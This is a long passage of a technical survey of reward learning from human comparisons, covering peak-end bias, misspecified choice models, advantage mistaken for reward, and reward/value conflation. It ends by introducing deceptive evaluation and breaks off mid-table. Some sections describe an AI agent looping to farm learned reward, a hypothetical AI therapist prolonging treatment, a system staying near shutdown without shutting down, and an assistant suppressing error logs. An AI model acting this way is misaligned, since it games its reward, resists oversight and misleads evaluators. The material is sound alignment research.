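Partial return can also fail when nothing outside the segment matters, because people may not add up what happens inside it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students.

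The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer one. A second version of the experiment removed the dial that students had used to report their discomfort from moment to moment, and 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

Suppose each ten seconds has a reward of −8 in the cold water and −6 in the slightly warmer water. The short trial then has a partial return of −48 and the long one has −66. Whatever the scale of the rewards, the partial-return model predicts that fewer than half the students choose the long trial.

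Scores that include more than the reward within the segment don't explain the choice either. Both trials end with the hand out of the water, so bootstrapped return is also higher for the short one. If a student could have taken his hand out after a minute, leaving it in was a mistake with a regret of 18, and the model again predicts a preference for the short trial. If he had no choice, neither trial involves any regret and the model predicts an even split.

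Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the *peak-and-end* pattern, in which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moment. With the same numbers, the short trial's worst and last moments are both 8, for an average of 8. The long trial's are 8 and 6, for an average of 7, so it seems less bad. Consistent with this, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly during the extra half-minute chose the long trial, while the other 11 split six to five in favour of the short one.

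Most students knew that the long trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge. The length they remembered had a correlation of only 0.16 with their choice, while their judgement of overall discomfort had a correlation of 0.80.

In reward learning, the evaluator usually watches someone or something else. Kahneman and colleagues describe two cases in which observers followed the same pattern. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people saw discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort. Doctors and nurses who attended colonoscopies also judged each patient's discomfort mainly by its worst and final moments, whether the procedure had lasted four minutes or over an hour.

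Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. They doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. If they are right, a learned reward that reproduced the students' choices perfectly would misrepresent what the students want, and a choice model can therefore predict people's answers without identifying their goals.

The students compared the trials from memory, with minutes between them, while evaluators in reward learning typically see two short video clips of equal length side by side. When the lengths are equal, neglect of duration can't affect the choice, but evaluators could still give too much weight to the worst and last moments. An evaluator who followed the peak-and-end pattern would prefer three steps with rewards of −5, −5 and −5 to three with rewards of −2, −2 and −8, although the first segment totals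 −15 and the second −12.

Christiano and colleagues gave their evaluators a rule for one such case, in which a robot arm reaches towards a dot. Evaluators were to prefer a clip where the arm stayed at an intermediate distance throughout to one where it was near the dot for part of the time and far away for the rest. Another option is to let the choice model learn how much each moment counts, as the Preference Transformer does.

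## Fitting accumulated reward to regret-based choices

A learner that assumes partial return gets a reward function from the evaluator's answers even if she doesn't judge by partial return, and nothing in the procedure fails visibly. The damage depends on how the learned reward differs from the true one. If the evaluator judges by regret, we can work out that difference exactly.

### Where a misspecified fit ends up

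Suppose an evaluator prefers one segment to another with probability *p* and the fitted model predicts *q*. The expected loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) measures how unpredictable the evaluator's choices are and doesn't depend on the reward function. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the fit therefore converges to the reward function with the smallest average divergence over the pairs the evaluator saw. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive this result for statistical models in general and cite White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for the exact conditions. More comparisons of the same kind don't correct the error, because they only bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward function.

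A different selection of pairs can lead to a different wrong answer. Suppose a learner on the tiled floor uses only two numbers, one for clean moves and one for moves onto the mud. An evaluator who judges by regret compares single moves from A2. She prefers going north to entering the mud 98% of the time, and going south to entering the mud 88% of the time. The learner's two numbers predict the same probability for both pairs, so the best fit matches her average answer:

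| Share of pairs with the north move | Fitted probability of preferring the clean move | Fitted gap between clean and muddy moves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 2.1 |

The true gap between a muddy move and a clean one is 4 points. Suppose the robot moves to a larger floor, where a strip of mud two tiles deep lies across the direct route and the way around is six moves longer. If each clean move loses 1 point, going around loses 6 extra points and crossing the mud loses 8, so the robot should go around. With a fitted gap of 2.6, the estimated loss from crossing is only 5.2 extra points, so the robot goes through the mud. With a gap of 3.5, the estimate is 7, so it goes around.

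### How much a small error in the model can matter

No choice model describes people perfectly, so reward learning is dependable only if small errors in the model lead to small errors in the learned reward. The general results on this question come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function by watching someone perform a task. Learning from pairwise comparisons has the same structure, although these results don't cover it directly.

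In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one pessimistic theorem and one optimistic one. The pessimistic one applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the learned one. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

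Their optimistic theorem limits the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\right]$$

The parameters θ* define the true reward, and θ̂ is the estimate. Halving the divergence with a better model of the person also halves the upper bound on the error. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, and *c* measures how strongly this condition holds. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

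They also tested the relationship on grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In one test, they recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the learned reward shrank steadily. The result is encouraging, but the learner in these tests had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

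Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. When a reward function is multiplied by 0.001, the result is very close to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders. They instead use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

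By this measure, they find that the usual models of behaviour can produce an error of nearly 1 from an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy. This can happen when a reward function consists almost entirely of potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies, plus a tiny part that does. Reversing the tiny part reverses the ranking but barely changes the behaviour of a person whose choices are noisy. A slightly wrong discount factor can also produce an error of about 0.5.

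These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. In the shaping example, the policies also differ very little in true return, so choosing the wrong one loses little return compared with the size of the person's noise. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't give the size of the error from a particular mistake people actually make.

Some realistic mistakes about how people choose cause large errors. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 simulation study of random tasks and a driving task, compares a learner that has a correct model of how its demonstrator departs from rationality with one that assumes noisy rationality. It found that the wrong assumption impaired learning much more than the irrationality itself did. In a grid example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward at the bottom because a reward at the top is too far away for her to consider. A learner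 that assumes she looks far ahead infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

A theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) helps separate harmless modeling mistakes from harmful ones. Suppose the assumed model would recover a good enough reward if it were correct. Using it on data from another source is then harmless exactly when the data look like what the model would generate from some altered reward function, and the alteration preserves whatever the learner needs, such as the set of optimal policies.

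Skalse and Abate also identify every change to a reward function that preserves the ranking of all policies in a given task. These changes are multiplying the reward by a positive number, applying potential-based shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward, and any combination of the three. Choices based on regret involve a change of this kind.

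### The learned reward is the optimal advantage

Knox and colleagues study this case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. They write the partial-return model and the regret model as one formula:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_t g(\sigma^1_t) - \sum_t g(\sigma^2_t)\right)$$

The function *g* assigns each step its reward in the partial-return model and its optimal advantage in the regret model. The learner is trained only on choices, so it fits whichever *g* produced them. If evaluators judge by regret, the learner finds the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward.

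On the tiled floor, for example, the moves north, west and south from A2 all have a true reward of −1, but their learned rewards are 0, −1 and −2.

A learner that gives every move its own number can reproduce the evaluator's choice probabilities perfectly. Its loss then matches that of a learner with the correct model, so checking how well it predicts her answers can't reveal the mistake. The two-number learner couldn't fit her answers perfectly because the same kind of move has a different advantage in different places.

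### Why the exact advantage still works as a reward

Training a policy on this mistaken reward gives the right behaviour if the learner has found the advantage exactly. Knox and colleagues prove this from the fact that the largest advantage in every state is 0:

1. No move earns more than 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0.
2. Every state has a move that earns exactly 0, so a policy that always makes such moves collects 0.
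3. The optimal value of every state under the mistaken reward is therefore 0.
4. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The next state is worth 0, so the action is worth only its immediate reward.
5. The best actions are those with the highest immediate reward. These are the actions with zero advantage, which are exactly the optimal actions under the true reward.

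This also means the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is optimal, since it multiplies a value of 0. In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 1.5 points on the next step, with a true discount factor of 0.9, waiting has an advantage of 0 and taking the point now has an advantage of −0.35. A policy trained on these advantages waits regardless of the discount factor the programmer chooses, whereas one trained on the true rewards with a factor of 0.5 would take the point now.

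The advantage is also a shaped version of the true reward. If the function used for potential-based shaping is the optimal state value, and γ is the discount factor, the shaped reward is

$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Averaging over the possible next states gives the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s). Skalse and Abate list both the shaping and the averaging as harmless alterations. The exact advantage therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including which ones are optimal, if training uses the true discount factor.

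This kind of shaping can make a policy easier to train, because the agent can tell from the immediate reward whether a move was good. Knox and colleagues compared rewards on 100 grid tasks using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. The algorithm learned faster with the exact advantage as its reward than with the true reward. It also learned faster with an advantage function estimated from 100,000 choices, but the improvement was smaller.

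In principle this training is unnecessary, because a learner that has the advantage function can pick the action with the highest advantage in each state without estimating future rewards. In the same experiment, this direct method did better than every version that used Q-learning.

The proof covers only the environment in which the evaluator made her judgements. Suppose someone later builds a wall between A3 and B3. The learned function still gives 0 for going east from A3, although the robot now bumps into the wall. A robot retrained on this function does best from A2 by going to A3 and pushing against the wall forever, since turning back would lose it 2 points. With the true reward, it would turn back and reach the goal in five moves. Adapting to such changes is one of the main reasons for learning a reward function.

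### How errors make loops look profitable

A real learner has limited data, so its estimates are approximate and the highest estimate in a state may not be 0. This matters when the agent can revisit a state.

When outcomes are deterministic and there is no discounting, the exact advantage adds up to the same total around such a loop as the true reward. The loop starts and ends in the same state, so the values that shaping adds and subtracts cancel. A loop that loses points under the true reward therefore also loses points under the exact advantage. Errors in an estimated advantage may not cancel.

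For example, a robot might have to leave a building with two rooms. From the left room it can only go to the right room. From the right room it can leave, which ends the task, or go back. The robot loses 1 point with every move, so the right room has a value of −1 and the left room −2.

| Move | True reward | Exact advantage | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room to right room | −1 | 0 | 1.2 |
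| Right room to exit | −1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Right room to left room | −1 | −2 | −1.0 |
| **Total for going back and forth once** | **−2** | **−2** | **0.2** |

An evaluator who compares each pair of moves ten times could easily give answers that fit these estimates. For instance, she might choose going right over leaving seven times, leaving over going back eight times, and going right over going back nine times. These answers determine the gaps between the estimates but not their overall level.

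A policy trained on the estimates gains 0.2 points each time it goes back and forth, so it never leaves. The direct method still leaves, because in the right room the estimate is 0.4 for leaving and −1.0 for going back. The errors make the trained policy fail because it adds up estimates from different states, while the direct method only compares estimates within one state.

The opposite error makes an agent stop too early. Suppose the robot is now a guard that earns 1 point each time it changes rooms and should patrol forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Changing rooms has an advantage of 0 and leaving has an advantage of −10. The learner estimates −0.3 for going right, −0.2 for going left and −6 for leaving. Summed without discounting, these estimates give patrolling forever a return of minus infinity and leaving a return of −6, so the trained guard leaves.

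The discount factor now matters. With a factor of 0.9, patrolling forever from the right room loses only about 2.5 points under the estimated reward, so the guard stays. With 0.99, it loses about 25 points, so the guard leaves. The proof that discounting is irrelevant doesn't apply here because it requires the highest advantage in every state to be exactly 0.

### Two possible corrections

A learner could make the highest estimate in each state 0 by subtracting it from all the estimates for that state. In the building with two rooms, the estimates would become 0 for going right, 0 for leaving and −1.4 for going back. Going back and forth would then lose points, so the robot would leave. When Knox and colleagues made this correction on 90 small grids, policies trained on the corrected estimates did exactly as well as the direct method.

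They nevertheless advise against it, because it makes sense only if evaluators judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the estimates are ordinary rewards, and the correction removes differences between states that the agent needs to plan ahead. The direct method has the same weakness. On the tiled floor, an agent using it with the true rewards would have no basis for choosing between the clean moves and would wander aimlessly.

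The other correction is to add steps with a reward of 0 after the end, as in the earlier remedy for the added constant. These extra steps also have no regret, so an evaluator who judges by regret should choose an extra step as often as leaving the building when she compares the two. If she does, the estimate for leaving becomes 0 and the others shift with it, to 0.8 for going right and −1.4 for going back. Going back and forth now loses 0.6 points, so the robot leaves, although the highest estimate in the left room is still too high.

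This correction works with both choice models because the extra steps have neither reward nor regret. Knox and colleagues tested it on 30 randomly generated grids, using three-step segments and a program that labeled comparisons according to regret. Policies trained on the estimates did poorly without the extra steps. Adding the steps improved performance significantly at every dataset size above 300 comparisons. It also moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, especially with more data, but the estimate didn't reach 0. The extra steps made no clear difference to the direct method.

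### Testing the prediction about loops

If any loop has a positive total under the estimated reward, an undiscounted policy trained on that reward will avoid ending the task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end the task. Knox and colleagues used this reasoning to predict when training on the estimates would do better or worse than the direct method.

They tested the prediction on 90 grids of at most ten tiles. On 60 of them, the best policy eventually ended the task. On the other 30, each ordinary move earned a point and the best policy continued forever. For each grid, they generated regret-based choices with and without noise, used segments of one or two steps, and trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, for a total of 1,080 runs.

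The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs with a difference, 73 matched the prediction. In the remaining two, both methods were near-optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grids that appear to be the same ones used to test it. But the hypothesis also follows from a simple argument about infinite loops, so it doesn't rest on these runs alone. A more serious limitation is that the prediction can't be made until the function has been learned. Knox and colleagues can't yet explain what makes the function's loops positive or negative, so a designer doesn't know in advance which bias to expect.

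Two labels in the paper contradict its main text. A table of predictions lists the wrong method as better in each case, and a caption attributes the benefit of the extra steps to the direct method. The explanation of loops and the appendix both support the opposite reading.

### Whether this explains the standard method's success

The partial-return model describes people's choices poorly, yet systems that use it often work well. Knox and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why. If people judge by regret, fitting the partial-return model produces a shaped reward that is easy to train on and has the right optimal policies. If they judge by partial return, it produces the intended reward. A researcher who doesn't know how people judge therefore has a reason to keep using the model.

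This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. All the choices in these tests came from a program that followed the regret model, and the learner kept a separate number for each action in each state of a small grid. Nobody has checked whether a large reward network trained on human answers contains advantages. Some successes also don't need this explanation. For instance, Christiano and colleagues' synthetic evaluator judged by partial return, so their learner had the correct model of its choices.

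Knox and colleagues report that the standard method, which here mistakes advantage for reward, only works in tasks of varying length if the data include extra steps after the task ends, a modification they call uncommon. Even then, the learned reward is often biased towards ending the task or avoiding its end. They warn readers against trusting the partial-return model, partly because developers rely on human feedback to make language models safe.

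The delivery experiment gives another reason for caution, because people gave the value of the start state only about half the weight that regret gives it. Suppose an evaluator follows these weights and gives full weight to the end state. A flexible learner would then fit

$$r + V^*(s') - \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s) = A^*(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s)$$

when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting. The best move in each state would have a learned reward of half the state's value instead of 0. For a van six moves from a destination worth 50 points, that is 22 points for a single move. Driving back and forth would then earn more than making the delivery, even with unlimited data and no estimation errors.

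## Fitting accumulated reward to choices about the future

People in the delivery experiment subtracted about half the value of the start state, whereas an evaluator who judges by bootstrapped return subtracts none of it. If a learner assumes that this evaluator judges by partial return, it counts the future reward she expects from the end state as reward the agent has already earned.

Marklund and colleagues describe this as a confusion between *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else. In some tasks, this confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour, even though one might expect an agent rewarded for being in promising places to do a task much as a person would.

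### How state value becomes the learned reward

Marklund and colleagues prove this for the simplest comparisons, in which both segments start in the same state and last one move. Rewards belong to states, so r(s) is the reward for a step spent in state *s*. Suppose one segment goes from s₀ to *s* and the other from s₀ to *s′*. The gap between their bootstrapped returns is

$$\left[ r(s_0) + V(s) \right] - \left[ r(s_0) + V(s') \right] = V(s) - V(s')$$

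The learner adds up the learned rewards of the states in each segment, including the last one, so the gap it uses is

$$\left[ \hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s) \right] - \left[ \hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s') \right] = \hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$$

Both gaps go into the same logistic function, which gives a different probability for every gap. With unlimited answers, the loss is therefore lowest when the two gaps are equal for every pair. If the pairs link all the states in a chain, adding the gaps along the chain gives

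$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

The true reward of the shared start state has cancelled, so it affects the learned reward only through the evaluator's expectations.

The proof requires that the evaluator's answers follow bootstrapped return with logistic noise, and that the learner can give every state its own reward. Every pair must show two single moves from the same state. Together, the pairs must connect all the states, where each pair links the two states its moves lead to. The evaluator's expectations don't have to be correct, because the argument works for any V.

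The learner must also count the reward of the end state. If it counted only the state where each move begins, the two segments would always have equal scores and it would learn nothing from these pairs.

### An agent that stops one step short

Marklund and colleagues then construct a task in which this learned reward does as much damage as possible. It has three states and two actions, and it never ends:

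| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Intermediate state with probability ε, otherwise common state | Common state |
| Intermediate state | −1 | Goal | Intermediate state |
| Goal | M | Common state | Common state |

Every action at the goal returns the agent to the common state. If the agent could stay at the goal, it would average M points per step. A repair crew faces a similar task when it waits at a depot for a call, pays for fuel to reach the customer, earns a large fee and returns to the depot.

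Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that moves to the intermediate state and stays there averages −1, the lowest possible, and Marklund and colleagues call any policy with that average severely misaligned.

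The total reward in an endless task has no limit, so a state's value here is the sum of future rewards after subtracting the best average reward per step, about 0.97, from each. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 97.06, because an agent in the common state expects to take 100 steps with no reward before reaching it, and each step falls 0.97 short of the average. A step in the intermediate state earns −1, which is 1.97 below the average, so the goal is worth 1.97 more, or 99.03.

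An evaluator with correct expectations almost always prefers arriving in the intermediate state to remaining in the common one. When she compares staying in the intermediate state with going on to the goal, she prefers the goal 88% of the time. These two comparisons connect all three states, so the learned reward equals state value plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies in an endless task, the averages per step are:

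| Policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 97.06 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The trained agent goes to the intermediate state and never leaves, even though the evaluator prefers that it continue to the goal and the learned reward is higher there. The agent stays because continuing would gain it less than 2 points and then return it to the common state for about 100 steps. It could spend less than 1% of its time at the goal, while it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

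An agent that looks only one step ahead would behave perfectly, choosing the goal from the intermediate state because 99.03 is more than 97.06. The learned function is a good guide to the next move, as the advantage function was for an agent that picked the highest advantage in each state. The failure comes from adding up the learned rewards over time. With these numbers, any discount factor above about 0.02 makes the agent stay in the intermediate state.

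The goal doesn't have to be very valuable for this to happen. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the state value averages −1 whenever

$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}$$

When ε is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01. Going to the goal is worthwhile under the true reward whenever M is more than 1, so the failure begins almost as soon as going there is worthwhile.

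### How much value it takes

A learned reward may contain only a little state value. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals a weighted average of the two:

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\, r(s) + \beta\, V^*(s)$$

Here *c* is positive, *k* is any constant, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. Their main theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the learned reward averages −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

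For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages per step under the mixed reward are:

| Share of state value (β) | Always move | Stay in the intermediate state | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | −1.00 | Goes to the goal |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.02 | Goes to the goal |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | Goes to the goal |
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.94 | Stays |
| 100% | 1.92 | 97.06 | Stays |

The agent's behaviour flips at just over 2%. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, which is why the theorem needs both conditions. With a goal worth a million points and a 1% chance of leaving the common state, the threshold is still about 1%. The threshold approaches zero only if the goal also becomes harder to revisit.

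The mistake can be confined to a single state. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20. With M at 100, the learned reward gives 5 points per step for staying there and 1.03 per step for always moving. Any learned reward above 0.99 in that state would also make staying earn more than moving, so an error of 2 points is enough in a task where the goal is worth 100.

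Better choice models could also have this problem, because a learner that tries to separate reward from value may leave a small amount of value in the reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that perfect separation may be too difficult.

### Why advantage is harmless and value is not

Knox and colleagues showed that the exact optimal advantage gives the right behaviour when a learner mistakes it for reward. Marklund and colleagues note the contrast with their own result but don't explain it. The explanation follows from the formula for the advantage, which in this kind of endless task is

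$$A^*(s,a) = r(s) - r^* + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s)$$

where r* is the best average reward. The last term subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. Changes in value therefore cancel when the agent returns to where it started. On the three states, entering the intermediate state raises the value by 97.06, going on to the goal raises it by 1.97, and returning to the common state lowers it by 99.03. The total is 0.

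An agent that stays in the intermediate state gains the 97.06 points once, when it arrives. If the learned reward is the state value alone, the agent gains 97.06 points on every step it spends there, and these points are never subtracted later.

| Policy | True reward | State value as reward | Optimal advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 97.06 | −1.97 |
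| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |

Using the advantage as the reward lowers every policy's average by 0.97, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Marklund and Van Roy prove a related result for discounted tasks, where the advantage can be relative to any policy, not only an optimal one. For any given starting state, using this advantage as the reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount.

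The evaluators in the two cases may even give the same answers. For the choice between staying in the intermediate state and going on to the goal, regret and bootstrapped return both predict that 88% of answers favour the goal, because the two options share a start value, which cancels. The reward the learner infers from these answers depends on which rewards its reward function can represent and which other pairs it is trained on.

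In the theorem, the learned reward depends only on the state, so the goal has the same reward wherever the agent came from. A learner with a separate number for every move is less constrained. Comparisons from a shared start state determine only the differences between the numbers for moves from that state, and both the advantage and the value of the next state can fit those differences.

Comparisons between segments that start in different states determine which function the learner finds. It finds the advantage if evaluators judge by regret, and the reward plus the value of the next state if they judge by bootstrapped return. Under the second function, staying in the intermediate state of the three-state example earns 96.06 points per step and always moving earns 2.89, so the agent still stays.

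The agent can also fail to reach the goal when evaluators fall between the two models. Suppose they give full weight to the end value but subtract only half the start value, roughly as people did in the delivery experiment. The agent then earns 47.5 points per step by staying in the intermediate state and 1.9 by always moving. It goes on to the goal only if evaluators subtract about 98% of the start value. Nobody has measured how people weigh start and end values in a task like this one, so the delivery weights are only a rough guide.

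Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. Marklund and colleagues recall an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent got reward for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances without reaching it. If it had lost as much reward for riding away as it got for riding closer, the rewards over each complete circle would have added up to zero.

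Another case they cite involves feedback that is closer to the advantage. In 2015, Ho and colleagues found that people giving feedback often rate how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that treats these ratings as immediate reward can end up staying in states that earn nothing. This doesn't contradict the result about the exact advantage, which is never positive. If people rate good moves above zero, the ratings for a loop of good moves can add up to a positive total.

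### Longer segments and the choice of pairs

The proof that the learner recovers state value covers only single moves. Marklund and colleagues say that with longer segments the learner recovers some blend of reward and value, and that severe misalignment still follows. They don't calculate the blend, but a small example on the three states shows how it can arise.

Suppose an evaluator compares three clips, each *n* steps long:

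| Clip | Bootstrapped return | For *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | 97.06 − *n* | 87.06 |
| Goes from the intermediate state to the goal, then waits in the common state | 99 | 99 |

A learner that adds up the rewards of the *n* states where the moves begin can fit all three clips perfectly. For ten-step clips, it gives the common state 0 points, the intermediate state 8.71 and the goal 90.29. The learner now spreads the evaluator's expectation of 97.06 points over ten steps instead of one. Under this reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 8.71 points per step, compared with 0.97 for always moving, so the agent stays.

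As the clips get longer, the learned reward for the intermediate state falls. Once the clips last 50 steps, about half the average wait in the common state, the agent goes on to the goal. The clip length needed therefore depends on the task, and a researcher who doesn't know the true reward can't easily work it out. A real dataset would also contain many other clips, and usually no single reward function would fit them all.

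Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, but with ten-step clips that wouldn't fix this failure, even though the evaluator would see the agent waiting in the intermediate state. The learned reward already predicts that she would almost always prefer the clip that reaches the goal, so these comparisons wouldn't correct it. The clip ends before most of the long wait that makes the agent avoid the goal.

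When no reward function fits all the answers, the learned one depends on which pairs the evaluator saw. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which action *a* earns 0 and action *b* earns 0.5 from the same state. Either action can lead to a bad state, worth −1, or a good state, worth 1.

If *a* leads to the good state and *b* to the bad one, the bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, and the evaluator prefers *a* 82% of the time. If the end states are swapped, she prefers *b* 92% of the time. A learner that assumes partial return and sees only these two pairs will rank *a* above *b* if the first pair makes up more than about 57% of the comparisons. Marklund and Van Roy add that this can happen even when the evaluator's expectations are entirely correct. If state values vary enough, the choice of pairs can make the learner rank the actions in any order.

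### Games, therapy and shutdown

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in tasks with two properties:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Their main real example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. They say that completing the level with the key ends the game, so the agent can never return to that success, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung and stayed there. A video of one such agent shows a high learned reward as it climbs. Van Roy uses the same example in the 2025 lecture notes *Reward Learning* but attributes the experiment to Christiano and colleagues.

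The behaviour fits the theory closely, but this fit doesn't show that the evaluators' expectations caused it. A reward network can also overestimate the reward for the top of a ladder because it has seen too few clips of an agent waiting there. Telling the two explanations apart would require fitting different choice models to the original answers.

In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward favoured nearly catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues treat this reward for near misses as a separate problem.

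Their example outside games is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer periods as treatment goes on. Suppose a learner fits a reward function to choices between transcripts of professional therapy. The function may reward each short success because it is a step towards recovery. A cured patient stops coming, so an AI therapist trained on this function could earn more reward by repeating one-minute exercises indefinitely. A company that noticed this could correct it, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the system might then pursue another intermediate goal that needs its own correction.

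They also apply the argument to shutdown. Researchers usually worry that an AI system will resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goals afterwards. Here the person wants the system to shut down, and the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown. The system can collect this reward only while it is running, so it has a reason to stay close to shutdown without shutting down.

Rewarding progress sometimes helps, as it did for the agent in Enduro. That game lacks the first of the two properties because a driver can overtake one car after another.

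### How far the result reaches

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for tasks with the two properties to future work. They acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

"Severe" here means only the worst result available in the task. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, the worst policy averages only 1.97 points per step less than the best. This narrow gap is also why such a small error can reverse the ranking. In another task, the harm from a reversal would depend on how bad the intermediate states are.

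Marklund and colleagues ran no experiments, and as of October 2026 there seem to be no independent tests of their result or published replies to it. The nearest later work is *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper about objectives that judge an agent by outcomes. It gives conditions under which virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and argues that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable outcomes. The three-state task has a similar pattern, since an agent that looks one step ahead reaches the goal while one that plans further ahead stops short of it. This similarity is not evidence of how often evaluators' expectations produce such a reward in practice.

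## Judgements shaped by what was seen, who judged and what was on offer

Evaluators can have false beliefs about the future even when they see everything that happens within a segment, but in many tasks they see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of people who rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it used.

### A limited view

An evaluator who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. Write *o* for what she observes, B(σ | o) for the probability she then gives to the sequence σ, and G(σ) for the return of that sequence. The paper assumes that she judges by the average return she believes occurred:

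$$\hat G(o) = \sum_\sigma B(\sigma \mid o)\, G(\sigma), \qquad P(o^1 \succ o^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat G(o^1) - \hat G(o^2))}}$$

Each observation still has a single score, and the curve is still logistic, but the score is not the sum of the rewards inside the segment. A learner that assumes it is assigns each sequence the return it appears to have, so training favours whatever looks good to the evaluator.

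In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The installation works half the time, and success earns 6 points. A failure loses 5 points if the error message is visible and 7 if the assistant suppresses it, because the user then doesn't find out. Not trying earns 0. The log is empty both after a suppressed failure and when the assistant doesn't try. The evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, so she values it at −1.4 points.

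| What the assistant does | True average return | Average return as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
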